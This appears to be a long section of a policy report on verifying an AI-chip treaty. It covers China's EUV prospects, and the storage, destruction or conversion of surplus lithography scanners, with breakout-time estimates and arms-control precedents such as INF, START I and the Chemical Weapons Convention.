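Export controls and import records can enforce an EUV ban only while ASML is the sole maker of EUV machines, and China has been trying to end that monopoly. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype EUV machine earlier that year. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made working chips, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), and it still had not by August 2026, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.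 Precision optics are one of the main obstacles, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

The latest announcement came in October 2026 from Langdao Silex, a two-year-old Shanghai startup. It demonstrated a light source, which is only one part of a scanner, with an output of just over 15 watts. The company says 90 percent of the source's components are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* says the company needs another three to five years to commercialise it. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. Exposure speed depends heavily on power, so a scanner with a 15-watt source might process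 about a sixteenth as many wafers as one with a 250-watt source.

Experts interviewed by Jo (2026) for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks the publicity about China's progress may be meant to persuade Washington that export controls are futile. China announced a home-grown DUV scanner years ago, but Ahn has yet to hear of its use in mass production.

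*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own immersion scanners for limited commercial use. Planned output is five machines a year, against ASML's 130, but five machines each making 3,000 exposures a day could process 9,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres. A treaty that removed imported scanners but let Chinese production continue would lose much of its effect within a year or two.

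Forecasts of when China will have EUV lithography, 2030 and more than a decade away, are too far apart to plan around. A treaty that banned EUV should therefore cover development as well as ownership, and provide for inspections of the laboratories and optics makers involved. China would find this easier to accept before it has a working machine than after it has spent billions of dollars more on one.

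### Whom a ceiling would favour

A ceiling takes no current capability from a state that is already at it. If the limit were 7 nanometres without EUV, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have to give up their best processes, while China would lose only the prospect of matching them. With current designs, a leading fab gets about 60 H100-equivalents from each wafer and a Chinese fab gets about 10. Under the ceiling, the leading fab would get about 20, so its advantage per wafer would fall from sixfold to twofold. SMIC would also start with the most experience of pushing DUV below 7 nanometres, which other chipmakers would need without EUV.

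A ceiling on new production also protects states that already have many chips. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. If chips last about five years, the American lead in stocks would shrink every year as old chips wore out and were replaced by slower ones from 7-nanometre lines. So a ceiling would favour the United States at first and China later. Each government could see some benefit in that, but the United States would have a growing reason to leave the treaty.

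The objection is strong against a ceiling on its own, but weaker if the treaty also caps each state's wafer production so that all have the same breakout time. For a breakout time of one year, a state that gets 60 H100-equivalents per wafer could keep about 2,800 wafers a month, and a state that gets 10 could keep 16,700. Few American negotiators would accept a sixth as many wafers as China. Under the ceiling, the more advanced state could keep 8,300 wafers a month, half as many as China. It would give up its most advanced chips in return for about three times as many wafers.

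## Moving surplus chipmaking tools into sealed storage

A cap on capacity or scanners leaves a state with surplus machines. An agreement could let the owner crate them and store them under seal in a guarded warehouse, as Iran did with its spare centrifuges. How much this lengthens breakout depends mainly on how long the machines take to return to production.

### Taking a scanner out

In Compound Semiconductor's *Productively Managing Equipment Relocations* (2016), the relocation company NSTAR describes how to remove a chipmaking tool. Engineers first document the tool's condition, save its last qualification results and copy its software. They flush out gases and chemicals, disconnect the tool from its utilities and cap the pipes. Then they label and wrap the loose parts and crate everything. On one job, NSTAR moved over 70 tools from Israel to Singapore, and the same engineers took them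 apart and put them back together.

A small tool can be ready to ship within weeks. The German chipmaker Infineon offered to dismantle a wet-chemistry tool in May 2026 and expected it to be available to the buyer in July, according to its used-equipment listing, *Wafer Fabrication Equipment*.

Moving an EUV scanner is a much larger job. In 2022 Intel moved one from its development fab in Oregon to Fab 34, a new plant in Ireland. It filled four Boeing 747 cargo planes and then more than 35 trucks, with pieces weighing up to 15 tonnes, according to Evertiq's *An ASML EUV system arrives at Intel's fab in Ireland*. Intel routinely moves used tools between fabs, according to a company statement in Chen's forum thread *Intel moves EUV litho track and scanner from Oregon to Ireland*, though some participants doubted that this applied to EUV machines.

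The warehouse needs clean, dry air at a steady temperature. Import Export Services' *A Successful Cleanroom Expansion for Plessey* (2026) describes how movers used climate-controlled storage for 90 tools in more than 500 crates when the British company Plessey expanded its clean room. Even in such storage, rubber seals harden, lubricants and batteries age, precise alignments drift, and traces of moisture or process chemicals can corrode metal and cloud optics. Most of this can be repaired with spare parts and time. ASML's *Refurbished systems* says that the company measures a machine's life in decades and that almost every system it has sold is still in use. But engineers look after those machines every day, so their long lives are weak evidence about the condition of a machine that has spent ten years in a crate.

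Storage is cheap, and the owner mainly loses the chips that the stored machines would have made. Samsung and SK Hynix have kept used machines in warehouses instead of selling them, for fear of breaching American export controls, according to Kaur's Reuters report, *Samsung, SK Hynix halt old equipment sales over fears of US backlash*. South Korean chipmakers' rent for such storage exceeded 20 billion won (about $14.6 million) a year, according to Fan and Wu in *South Korean manufacturers rumored to consider 'full liquidation' of old equipment*. A single EUV scanner can cost over 20 times as much.

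### Putting it back

The Irish scanner is the best public evidence on moving an EUV machine. TechPowerUp's *Intel Installs First EUV Tool in Irish Fab 34* (2022) reports that it had arrived by early April 2022, and I-Connect007's *First EUV Light Marks Intel 4 Milestone in Ireland* (2022) reports that it first generated EUV light in late December. Reassembly therefore took eight to nine months, and Intel says over 100 ASML staff supported the work. First light shows only that the light source works, so the engineers still had to align the machine, print test patterns and qualify it on real wafers.

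But Intel was still building the rest of the fab and may have had little reason to hurry. Rapidus, a Japanese chip startup, was much faster. According to TrendForce (2025), it received an EUV scanner in December 2024 and made its first successful exposure about three months later, on 1 April 2025, a pace its chief executive called unprecedented. Tom's Hardware reports that the machine weighs 71 tonnes and is assembled in four stages. Slides by the chief executive, Koike (2025), show the first batch of wafers entering the line in mid-June and working test transistors by 10 July. Unlike Rapidus, which had a new machine and its maker's help, a state that had just left a treaty would have an old machine and probably no help.

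ASML's newest type, the high-NA EUV scanner, is larger still. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*, Intel's first one needed 250 engineers for about six months, followed by calibration. ASML had shipped a later model by July 2025 (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*). Intel finished acceptance testing, which checks that a delivered machine meets its specifications, by mid-December (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*).

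Moving a whole fab takes longer. Texas Instruments bought the tools of a bankrupt memory plant in Virginia for $172 million and planned to start moving them into a Texas building in October 2009, with first output by the end of 2010 (Semiconductor Digest, 2009). SK Hynix sold 1,206 tools from an older fab in South Korea to its joint venture in Wuxi, China, for 194 billion won (Yole Group). Installation in Wuxi began in December 2019 (SemiMedia), and the plant started operating a year later (Wuxi municipal government, 2020). SK Hynix told Evertiq that the last tools would not move until the first half of 2022 (*SK hynix System IC relocation to China is still ongoing*). Both companies were following a business plan, so a state in a hurry could probably move faster.

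### The reference case with 90 percent in storage

Suppose the reference state keeps enough tools for 2,000 wafers a month and stores the tools for the other 18,000. If it breaks out, the stored tools start processing wafers again after R months.

The remaining tools supply 60,000 H100-equivalents a month from month 6. Wafers started on the returned tools need three months of processing and one of packaging and testing, so these tools add 540,000 a month from month R + 4. The state reaches a million when

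60,000 × (T − 6) + 540,000 × (T − R − 4) = 1,000,000

which simplifies to T = 0.9R + 5.87.

If the tools return in nine months, their first accelerators arrive in month 13. By then the small fab has made 420,000 accelerators, from seven months of output at 60,000 a month. The remaining 580,000 take just under a month at the full rate of 600,000 a month, so T is 14.0 months. If the tools return in three months, the small fab has made 60,000 by month 7, and the other 940,000 take 1.6 months. T is then 8.6 months, less than a month longer than with no storage at all.

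If the state had destroyed the surplus tools, breakout would take 22.7 months. Storage gives the same breakout time only if the returned tools deliver nothing before then, so R must be at least 22.7 − 4 = 18.7 months. For a breakout time of one year, R must be at least 6.8 months.

The next table shows what breakout time would be if the stored tools took as long as the real machines did.

| Precedent | Months | Breakout time in months |
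|---|---|---|
| Rapidus: delivery to first exposure | 3 | 8.6 |
| Intel, high-NA: shipment to acceptance | 5 | 10.4 |
| Intel, Ireland: arrival to first light | 8 to 9 | 13.1 to 14.0 |
| SK Hynix: first installation to operation | 12 | 16.7 |
| Texas Instruments: move-in to planned first output | 14 | 18.5 |

The times for Rapidus and Intel stop before volume production, so they are too short. The other two include commercial delays and are probably too long. Six to twelve months seems a fair guess for a competent state without the makers' help, which would give a breakout time of 11 to 17 months. None of the precedents reaches 18.7 months.

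These figures assume that all the machines return at once. In the earlier illustration, the reference state had 18 scanners, so it would store 16. At more than 100 specialists per scanner, as in Ireland, reinstalling them all together would take over 1,600 people, or about a sixth of ASML's worldwide customer-support staff. If the state could reinstall only a quarter of the machines at a time, with batches returning after three, six, nine and twelve months, breakout would take 11.1 months instead of 8.6.

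Storage also makes secret preparation less useful. If the reference state has all its tools running and prepares its masks in secret, it saves two months. With nine-tenths of the tools in storage for nine months, the same preparation saves about six days, because the new masks can't be used until the scanners are available.

### What has to go into storage

A skilled fab could break out in 8.5 months without EUV, so a treaty also has to require sealed storage for every immersion scanner above the permitted number, including those in research laboratories.

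Each scanner works with a resist track, a machine that coats the wafer with light-sensitive material before exposure and bakes and develops it afterwards. Intel sent the track to Ireland about three months before the scanner. Storing the track too adds no delay if the scanner takes longer to reinstall, since the two can be reinstalled at the same time. But it helps guard against a hidden scanner, which would also need a track. The same is true of the tools that measure how accurately layers are aligned.

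Storing all of a fab's tools other than scanners would be a huge undertaking, since a typical Intel fab has about 1,200 advanced tools. Many of these other tools are also easier to replace than scanners. Namdar and Saénz (2024), in *The Potential Role of the Secondary Market for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, counted 7,927 used tools on nine trading sites. Only 177 were for lithography, compared with 1,932 for measurement. A state might therefore replace some of a fab's stored tools on the used market, but probably not its best scanners.

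The room a scanner leaves behind may matter as much as the scanner. Intel needed 18 months of design and construction to prepare the Irish building. The machine there spans four floors, with vacuum pumps in the basement, a laser under the clean room and a crane in the ceiling. If the state keeps all this in working order, it can start reinstalling the scanner immediately. If the treaty requires the state to strip out the pipes, power supplies and supports, it must rebuild them first. The state would still have its drawings, so it might need only half as long as Intel. Nine months of rebuilding and nine of installation would make R 18 months and T 22.1, almost as long as if the state had destroyed the machines. Inspectors would then have to watch for new rooms of the right shape, because the state could build them before it withdrew from the treaty.

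Owners will resist this. ETNews reported that SK Hynix chose to keep the clean room in working order when it emptied its South Korean fab, and the industry immediately began discussing which chips might be made there next.

### Keeping custody

Inspectors need to know that the crates hold complete, working scanners. A state could keep the best mirrors and pack damaged ones in their place. To prevent this, inspectors could watch each scanner print test wafers before it is dismantled, record the serial numbers of its main modules and stay with the modules until the crates are closed. ASML's sales and service records would provide a separate count of how many scanners each state should have.

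Inspectors would then seal the crates and the building. The IAEA's standard seal has long been a thin wire threaded through a latch, with its ends pinched between two coin-sized metal discs. Such seals reveal tampering but don't prevent entry (WUSF, 2005; Sandia National Laboratories, 2024). Nobody can refit a broken seal without new discs, which are very hard to counterfeit. The IAEA has since adopted a seal of aluminium and polycarbonate, which has a unique etched pattern and needs no power or maintenance.

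A seal reveals removal but does not prevent it. A state that has openly withdrawn can cut the seal in seconds, so sealing adds nothing to breakout time. It does help other governments learn of a secret breakout sooner, which leaves them more time to respond. If inspectors visited the warehouse only every six months and nothing else reported a broken seal, a state could secretly use up six of the 14.0 months it needs for breakout. Electronic seals that report at once, or cameras that inspectors watch remotely, would remove most of this delay. Unannounced visits would help to catch a state that had learned to fool the equipment.

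Inspectors could also check everything that leaves the site. According to Uppsala University (2026), under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. An EUV scanner takes 35 trucks to move, so it would be hard to smuggle past inspectors like these. A single mirror or circuit board might get through, so inspectors should be able to open smaller loads.

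Sealed storage is weakest when tools move between sites. Two rules proposed for AI chips would also suit stored tools. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, and for international transfers both states must agree on routing and custody with the inspectors. Scher and colleagues also suggest that inspectors should be able to reach each monitored chip site from an international airport within 12 hours.

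It is hard to restore custody of stored tools once it has been lost. Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment in June 2022, and the agency later reported that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and inventory of centrifuges (Ford 2025). A gap in the records would matter less for scanners if inspectors could return, because there are far fewer scanners than centrifuges and only the Netherlands can yet make EUV scanners. But the inspectors would have to retest the machines as well as count them.

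Nuclear inspections have an encouraging record at declared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest system used under each of three kinds of nuclear treaty. An earlier system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones. A treaty on chipmaking tools would probably follow the same pattern, with most of the risk in machines that never reached the warehouse.

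### Where to keep the tools

The next table compares four arrangements in the reference case, assuming that reinstallation takes nine months.

| Place | Added delay | Breakout time in months | Likely objection from the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the fab | None | 14.0 | Inspectors stay close to a working fab |
| Elsewhere in the country | About a month | 14.9 | Extra transport and risk of damage |
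| In a third state | Until the host releases them | Up to 22.7 | Another government controls its machines |
| Machines at home, key modules abroad | Until the owner recovers or replaces the modules | Up to 22.7 | The same, but for fewer parts |

Storage beside the fab is the easiest for the tools' owner to accept, because the owner avoids a long move and can watch the tools. But if the state withdraws from the treaty, nothing would stop it from moving them straight back into the clean room.

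Storing the tools in a distant warehouse in the same country adds little time, since a month of trucking adds only 0.9 months to breakout, but it makes breakout easier to see. Moving 16 EUV scanners, at 35 truckloads each, would take about 560 truckloads, and other governments could see from the convoys that the state was preparing to make chips. They could also block or attack a remote warehouse with less harm to civilians than if they did the same to a fab in a city.

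Only storage abroad puts the machines beyond the owner's reach. If the host refuses to release them, storage delays breakout as effectively as destruction. The delay depends on the host, which might give in to threats or money, or change its government. A treaty could require the host to keep the machines until both sides agreed to their return or ended the treaty by consent. Even so, the United States or China seems unlikely to send several billion dollars' worth of its best industrial equipment to another country. China would be especially wary of the Netherlands, which has the most expertise in storing ASML's machines but also restricts their sale to China.

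Holding a few modules abroad would be a better compromise. The best candidates are the projection optics, because the German company Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optical parts, as Tom's Hardware reports. The scanner is useless without these optics, and a state that couldn't make them might wait years for replacements. Engineers would also have to realign the machine after reinstalling them. Parts that fabs keep in stock because they wear out would be a poor choice, since the state might have spares.

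The host would hold some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets. If the United States and China held each other's modules, China would have the optics that it has struggled to copy. A neutral host and sealed containers designed with help from ASML and Zeiss would reduce this risk. The arrangement would become less effective for China's own immersion scanners as China's optics industry improved, so inspectors would have to follow that industry closely.

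### The case for storage

Even if reinstallation takes nine months, storing the tools adds only 6.3 months to breakout time, less than half the 15 months that destroying them adds. The main reason to choose storage anyway is that a state may sign sooner if it can get its machines back. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments' views of AI to change faster than their views on most policies, so they will probably prefer agreements with a plausible way out. Finke also argues that members are more likely to violate an agreement that gives them too little flexibility.

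Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all consent. If they did so because AI had become safe enough to develop, stored scanners could be back in use within about a year. Replacing destroyed ones would take longer. ASML is making about 65 standard EUV scanners in 2026 and is almost fully booked for 2027, so replacing even the reference state's 16 would take a quarter of one year's output. Finke also envisages raising the limits in steps, and inspectors could release tools in matching batches.

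A state that fears its rivals will see the same convenience as a danger. Whether 14 months is enough for that state depends on how quickly it thinks other governments would act, and it has good reason to ask for modules to be stored abroad from the start. But it may be easier to introduce foreign storage in stages. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems replaced weaker ones. Governments could begin with sealed warehouses at home, time a supervised reinstallation of one scanner, and send the optics abroad if the reinstallation took less than the 6.8 months that a one-year breakout time requires.

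## Destroying or permanently disabling surplus tools

The surest way to keep a state from reinstalling surplus tools is to destroy them. If the reference state destroys nine-tenths of its capacity, breakout takes 22.7 months, compared with 14.0 if it stores the same tools and can reinstall them in nine months. The sooner the state could get replacements, the less of that gain would last. Some parts of a scanner are much harder to replace than others, and destroying only those parts may be enough.

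### The parts that take longest to replace

The optics are probably the slowest part of an EUV scanner to replace. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors, six of which project the mask pattern onto the wafer. Zeiss, ASML's only supplier of these mirrors, polishes each one to within a fraction of a nanometre and coats it with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. In an immersion DUV scanner, the equivalent part is a heavy column of lenses. Zeiss makes these for ASML, and the Japanese company Nikon makes them for its own scanners.

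The light source is probably the next slowest. In ASML's EUV machines, a laser from the German company Trumpf hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and the hot tin gives off EUV light. A state could build a weaker source, as the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex is trying to do, and accept slower exposures. It couldn't compromise on the optics in the same way, because longer exposures don't correct the blur from a misshapen mirror.

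The stages, which carry the wafer and the photomask, have to move fast and stop within about a nanometre of the right place. They depend on motors, sensors and software. Many industrial countries have experience with these, so the stages are probably the easiest of the three to replace.

To disable a tool permanently, the state has to destroy the mirrors or lenses themselves. Scratching a mirror's coating may not be enough, since a skilled optics maker might strip and recoat it. The state also has to destroy spare optics, including any in repair depots and research laboratories. As with storage, resist tracks and the tools that measure overlay are worth including as a second barrier, because they are harder to replace than etching and deposition tools.

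The state also has to destroy the same part in every surplus scanner. If it broke the optics of eight scanners and the stages of the other eight, it could combine the intact parts into eight working machines. If that took nine months, breakout would take 14.8 months, hardly longer than with storage.

### Scrap the whole machine or only part of it?

| Method | What the owner keeps | How sure inspectors can be | Time to undo |
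|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapping the whole scanner | Scrap metal | Very sure | The wait for a new scanner, plus installation |
| Destroying the optics | Laser, stages, frame and pumps | Sure, if no spare optics exist | The wait for new optics, plus fitting and alignment |
| Permanent downgrading | A working but less precise scanner | Less sure, because the machine still runs | The wait for better optics, plus fitting and alignment |

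Scrapping its 16 surplus EUV scanners would cost the reference state $3.2 billion if a used scanner is worth $200 million, a round figure for illustration. Breakout would take 8.7 months longer than if the scanners were stored, so each extra month would cost about $370 million.

Destroying only the optics might delay breakout almost as long as destroying the whole machine, and the owner could sell some of the other parts. If the state got new optics within a year and needed six more months to fit and align them, breakout would take 22.1 months. But the remaining parts could serve as spares for the scanners still in use, or a state could copy them. A state close to making its own optics should have to scrap the whole machine.

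Downgrading has a precedent in START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, required owners of missile-launching trucks to remove the launching gear and cut at least 0.78 metres off the chassis behind the rear axle. They could then use the trucks for other work but couldn't attach anything that made the chassis longer again.

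The equivalent for an immersion scanner would be to destroy its lens and fit one that works without water. With a numerical aperture of 0.93, the finest pitch would rise from 71 nanometres to

2 × 0.25 × 193 / 0.93 = 104 nanometres.

That loss is smaller than it looks, because SMIC's quadruple patterning can start from lines as much as 130 nanometres apart. The downgraded scanner would need more exposures for the less regular layers, and yields would probably fall. But it might still make 7-nanometre chips, so downgrading is too weak a measure for a state with SMIC's experience. Downgrading EUV scanners makes little sense, because cheaper DUV machines can already do the coarser work.

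### How inspectors have confirmed destruction

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. They had three years to eliminate the longer-range missiles and 18 months to eliminate the rest. Over three years, the two countries together eliminated an average of about 75 missiles a month.

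Under the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, the owner had to give at least 30 days' notice of when and where it would begin destroying a missile. The journey to the elimination site could take no more than 25 days. Within 48 hours of arrival, the owner had to report the route, including the missile's position at least once every four days of the journey.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* sets out how the missile systems were destroyed. Just before destruction, an inspector from the other side confirmed the type and number of the items. The owner typically burned or blew up the missile's stages and crushed its front section. It cut launcher parts into two roughly equal pieces at points away from the assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt them back together. Representatives of both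 countries then confirmed the result in writing, and the owner reported the new totals within 48 hours.

It would be a serious mistake for a chip treaty to copy the exemption that let each country remove a missile's nuclear warhead and guidance parts before destroying the rest. If a chipmaker could remove a scanner's optics before destroying it, the chipmaker would keep the most important part.

START I also set deadlines for individual weapons. A country had 60 days to finish cutting up a bomber and 180 days to destroy a missile silo, either by digging it out to a depth of at least eight metres or with explosives to a depth of at least six. The silo's remains then had to stay visible to satellites for another 90 days. Inspectors read each mobile missile's unique identifier before watching its destruction.

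The agreed method for eliminating a bomber began with cutting off its tail, but some bombers have no tail. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis*, these could not be eliminated until a joint commission had agreed on a procedure. A chip treaty will need the same rule for new kinds of tool, such as a Chinese EUV scanner with a different light source. The scanner would count as a working machine until both sides agreed how to destroy it.

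The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model because it covers factories. The OPCW, which runs the inspections, describes the rules in *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. Each state had to declare its plants' capacity, buildings and specialised equipment, including spare parts. It also had to declare any production equipment it had sent abroad or received since 1946. Inspectors first visited each plant 90 to 120 days after the convention took effect for that state.

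While a plant waited for destruction, the state disconnected the equipment, blocked pipes and cut off road and rail access for heavy transport. It could maintain the plant only for safety and couldn't replace any process equipment. It submitted a detailed plan at least 180 days before destruction and was supposed to agree it with the organisation's Executive Council at least 60 days before work began. Inspectors watched the state destroy the equipment and buildings, though states could convert some plants to peaceful production instead. Scher and colleagues note that states declared 97 such plants and have since destroyed most of them under verification.

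### Destroying a scanner, step by step

An agreement could combine these procedures as follows:

1. At least 180 days ahead, the owner lists its surplus scanners, resist tracks and spare optics, and proposes how to destroy each item. Inspectors and owner settle the plan at least 60 days ahead.
2. The owner gives 30 days' notice of the date. Inspectors test the scanner and record its serial numbers, as they would before storage.
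3. The owner dismantles the scanner under observation. Inspectors seal the modules and accompany them to the elimination site, where they must arrive within 25 days.
4. Immediately before destruction, inspectors check the seals and serial numbers again. They also measure the shape and reflectivity of the mirrors, in case the owner has moved genuine labels to dummies.
5. Workers break every mirror and lens, crush the light source, and cut the stages and frame in two away from the joints.
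6. Workers grind up the broken optics and melt the metal while inspectors watch.
7. Both sides sign a report within 48 hours. Only then does the scanner stop counting towards the owner's cap.

Breaking the optics at the fab would be safer than moving them first, because the trucks leaving the fab would then carry much less worth stealing. The START I treaty used the same approach for missile silos, which countries destroyed in place.

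Grinding up the optics would also protect trade secrets, since a rival could learn how Zeiss builds up the coating from even a fragment of mirror. The INF Treaty dealt with a similar problem by forbidding either country to attach measuring instruments to missile stages before burning them. A chip treaty could forbid owners to take optics apart for study before destroying them.

Inspectors should check every scanner, because one hidden machine can make a large difference. Baker gives a formula for how many AI chips inspectors must sample from a large stock to have a good chance of finding a violation, but the reference state has only 16 surplus scanners, so inspectors don't need to sample them.

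Baker also describes how elimination sites could work for both AI chips and chipmaking machines. The main danger is that a state reports melting a machine but secretly keeps it. Baker suggests that inspectors attend the destruction and that unattended surveillance equipment record it. Another option is to store the items until they are unusable or obsolete, then destroy them. Baker presents these measures as evidence that nuclear methods could work for AI, without recommending them as policy.

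The waiting period suits chips better than scanners. AI chips become obsolete within several years, at least while new designs keep getting faster, but scanners can last for decades. A state required to store its scanners for ten years before destroying them could leave the treaty in year nine and still recover much of their value.

Under the MIRI draft, a broken or surplus AI chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may sell its parts without permission. The draft has no such certification for chipmaking tools. It requires oversight when a fab closes or changes its purpose, and monitoring of the site then ends. A treaty that relied on destroying scanners would need to extend the chip rule to them.

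The order of destruction also matters, because most of the extra breakout time comes at the end. Breakout would take the reference state 9.3 months after it had destroyed half its capacity, 12.7 months after three-quarters, and 22.7 months after nine-tenths. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave states up to ten years to destroy their most sensitive plants, in three stages. A chip treaty with a similar schedule would provide little protection for most of the decade.

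The INF Treaty took a better approach to shorter-range missiles, giving each country 90 days to move all its deployed ones to elimination sites, where they stayed until destruction. A chip treaty could likewise require states to take all surplus scanners out of service within months and then destroy them more slowly. Until the scanners were destroyed, breakout would take about as long as it would if they were only stored.

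### How soon replacements could arrive

Destroying weapons doesn't remove the ability to build new ones. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, citing a new Russian missile that violated it. According to Baker, the United States accused Russia of the violation about five years after the missile's development began. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles the Soviet Union had before the treaty. Elimination had therefore worked well for decades, but Russia still had the engineers and factories to build new missiles.

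How soon a state can replace its chip tools depends on production rates. Replacement scanners shorten the reference state's breakout time only if they start processing wafers within 18.7 months. ASML finishes a standard EUV scanner about every five and a half days, but its order book is so full that an ordinary customer would probably wait at least a year for delivery. Installation takes another nine months, so the scanners would then start work in month 21 at the earliest, too late to shorten breakout.

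A state that controlled a toolmaker could get new tools ahead of other customers. The next table assumes that the state takes the toolmaker's whole output from the day it decides to break out, installs each scanner in nine months and can get all the other tools it needs.

| Source of replacement scanners | Breakout time in months |
|---|---|
| None, or orders that take a year to arrive | 22.7 |
| Domestic immersion scanners, five a year | 19.4 |
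| EUV factory with a tenth of ASML's output | 18.9 |
| EUV factory with ASML's output | 15.3 |
| 16 finished EUV scanners in a toolmaker's warehouse | 14.0 |

The row for immersion scanners is based on the planned Chinese output of five scanners a year and on 7-nanometre chips made at a mature yield. At SMIC's probable yields, the delay would be longer. In some cases, installation speed affects breakout time more than factory size does. If the state matched the three months that Rapidus took from delivery to first exposure, breakout time with a factory of ASML's output would fall to 10.0 months.

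Toolmakers' finished machines need the same treatment as machines in fabs. Otherwise, a government could destroy 16 old scanners while a toolmaker kept 16 new ones in a warehouse, and breakout would take no longer than if the old ones had been stored.

No country can make ASML's scanners alone. ASML assembles them in the Netherlands, Zeiss and Trumpf supply parts from Germany, and ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources. If the United States withdrew from the treaty, it would need Dutch and German help to replace its EUV scanners. It could threaten to withhold light sources, but doing so would stop production of the scanners it wanted. Its allies might still help willingly, especially if they thought China was about to withdraw too.

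China couldn't count on any of these suppliers, so if it destroyed its imported immersion scanners, it would have to rely on its own small production to replace them. Destroying the same tools would therefore set China back for longer than the United States, and Chinese negotiators would have good reason to object. They might agree if inspectors also counted scanners at ASML and Nikon, and if each new machine could leave the factory only after the buyer had destroyed an old one.

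Such a rule would also shrink the toolmakers. If every state cut its advanced capacity by 90 percent, ASML might need to make only a tenth as many EUV scanners. As the table shows, that alone would add 3.6 months to the breakout time of a state that gained control of the whole industry.

### Should states dismantle the whole supply chain?

Some advocates of a long halt to AI development would go much further and destroy most AI chips, close the advanced fabs, scrap the EUV scanners and the equipment that makes them, and break up the teams that know how to build them. Governments would compensate the owners. Scher and colleagues' estimate that rebuilding would take a decade or more applies to dismantling on this scale.

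Advocates mainly argue that a treaty may eventually collapse. If the fabs and chips still exist at that point, the race can resume at once; otherwise, everyone must first spend years on construction that other governments can see. Barnett and colleagues support part of this argument. They consider closed fabs and new construction easy to check, and they say that a moratorium on new AI chips might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips or research.

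Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that that estimate depends on acting early. In 2025 they expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years, and a moratorium that begins after such growth would leave far more chips in use. Some advocates also accept that governments might have to watch former chip engineers to keep them from making chips in secret, which would be intrusive even if it affected few people.

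In an online discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, one commenter argued that a secret project with 100,000 AI chips would gain little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions of them, but might gain a large one after everyone else had given theirs up. The commenter imagined negotiations dragging on until 2040 while such a project improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and came within a few years of automating AI research. The commenter still thought that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A, or better.

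How much this matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that one government will dominate the others, the hidden project's share of the world's computing power matters most, and dismantling increases that share. The absolute number of hidden chips matters more if the worry is that anyone at all will build a superintelligence beyond human control. Scher and colleagues emphasise this number, which dismantling doesn't increase. Hidden chips also wear out, so a project that hid its chips in 2030 would need replacements by 2040 and would struggle to get them without fabs.

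Scher and colleagues doubt that a longer breakout time is "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips", because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use. The advocates reply that consumers would lose little besides AI, since phones and laptops have improved only modestly in recent years. This understates the loss, because the fabs that make AI chips also make the processors for new phones and computers, and old devices eventually need replacing.

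The objection about cost is much weaker against destroying only surplus tools. Existing AI services could continue, and a tenth of the fabs' capacity would remain to replace worn-out chips. The cost to makers of phones and computers would still be high, but it comes from the cap on capacity and would be the same if the tools were stored. Destroying the tools would also eliminate their value and slow recovery if governments later decide that the limits are no longer necessary.

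## Converting advanced fabs to monitored civilian production

A state could also refit its surplus advanced fabs to make mature-node chips, which use older processes, for cars, power equipment or appliances. The owner would keep a business and a workforce, and carmakers would get more of the chips whose shortage cost them so much in 2021. But a fab in daily use could start making AI chips sooner than an empty one, so the breakout time depends on what the refit removes.

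### What changes inside the fab

Most machines can stay, because a tool that etches or coats very fine patterns can usually handle coarser ones too. Lithography requirements change the most, since a 65-nanometre chip doesn't need immersion scanners.

| Equipment | Use in mature-node production | In a thorough conversion |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners and their tracks | None | Leave |
| Immersion DUV scanners | Finest layers at about 40 nm and below | Leave, or only the necessary number stay |
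| Dry DUV scanners | Most layers | Stay |
| Etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing tools | Nearly every layer | Mostly stay |
| The most precise measuring tools | Little | Leave |
| Tools for deep trenches, thick metal and thinned wafers | Many power chips | Arrive |

Engineers also replace the recipes, which are the settings for each step, such as gases, temperatures and times. The new products need new photomasks. A treaty could require the owner to destroy the old masks and delete the old recipes, but recipes are computer files, so nobody could prove that no copy survived.

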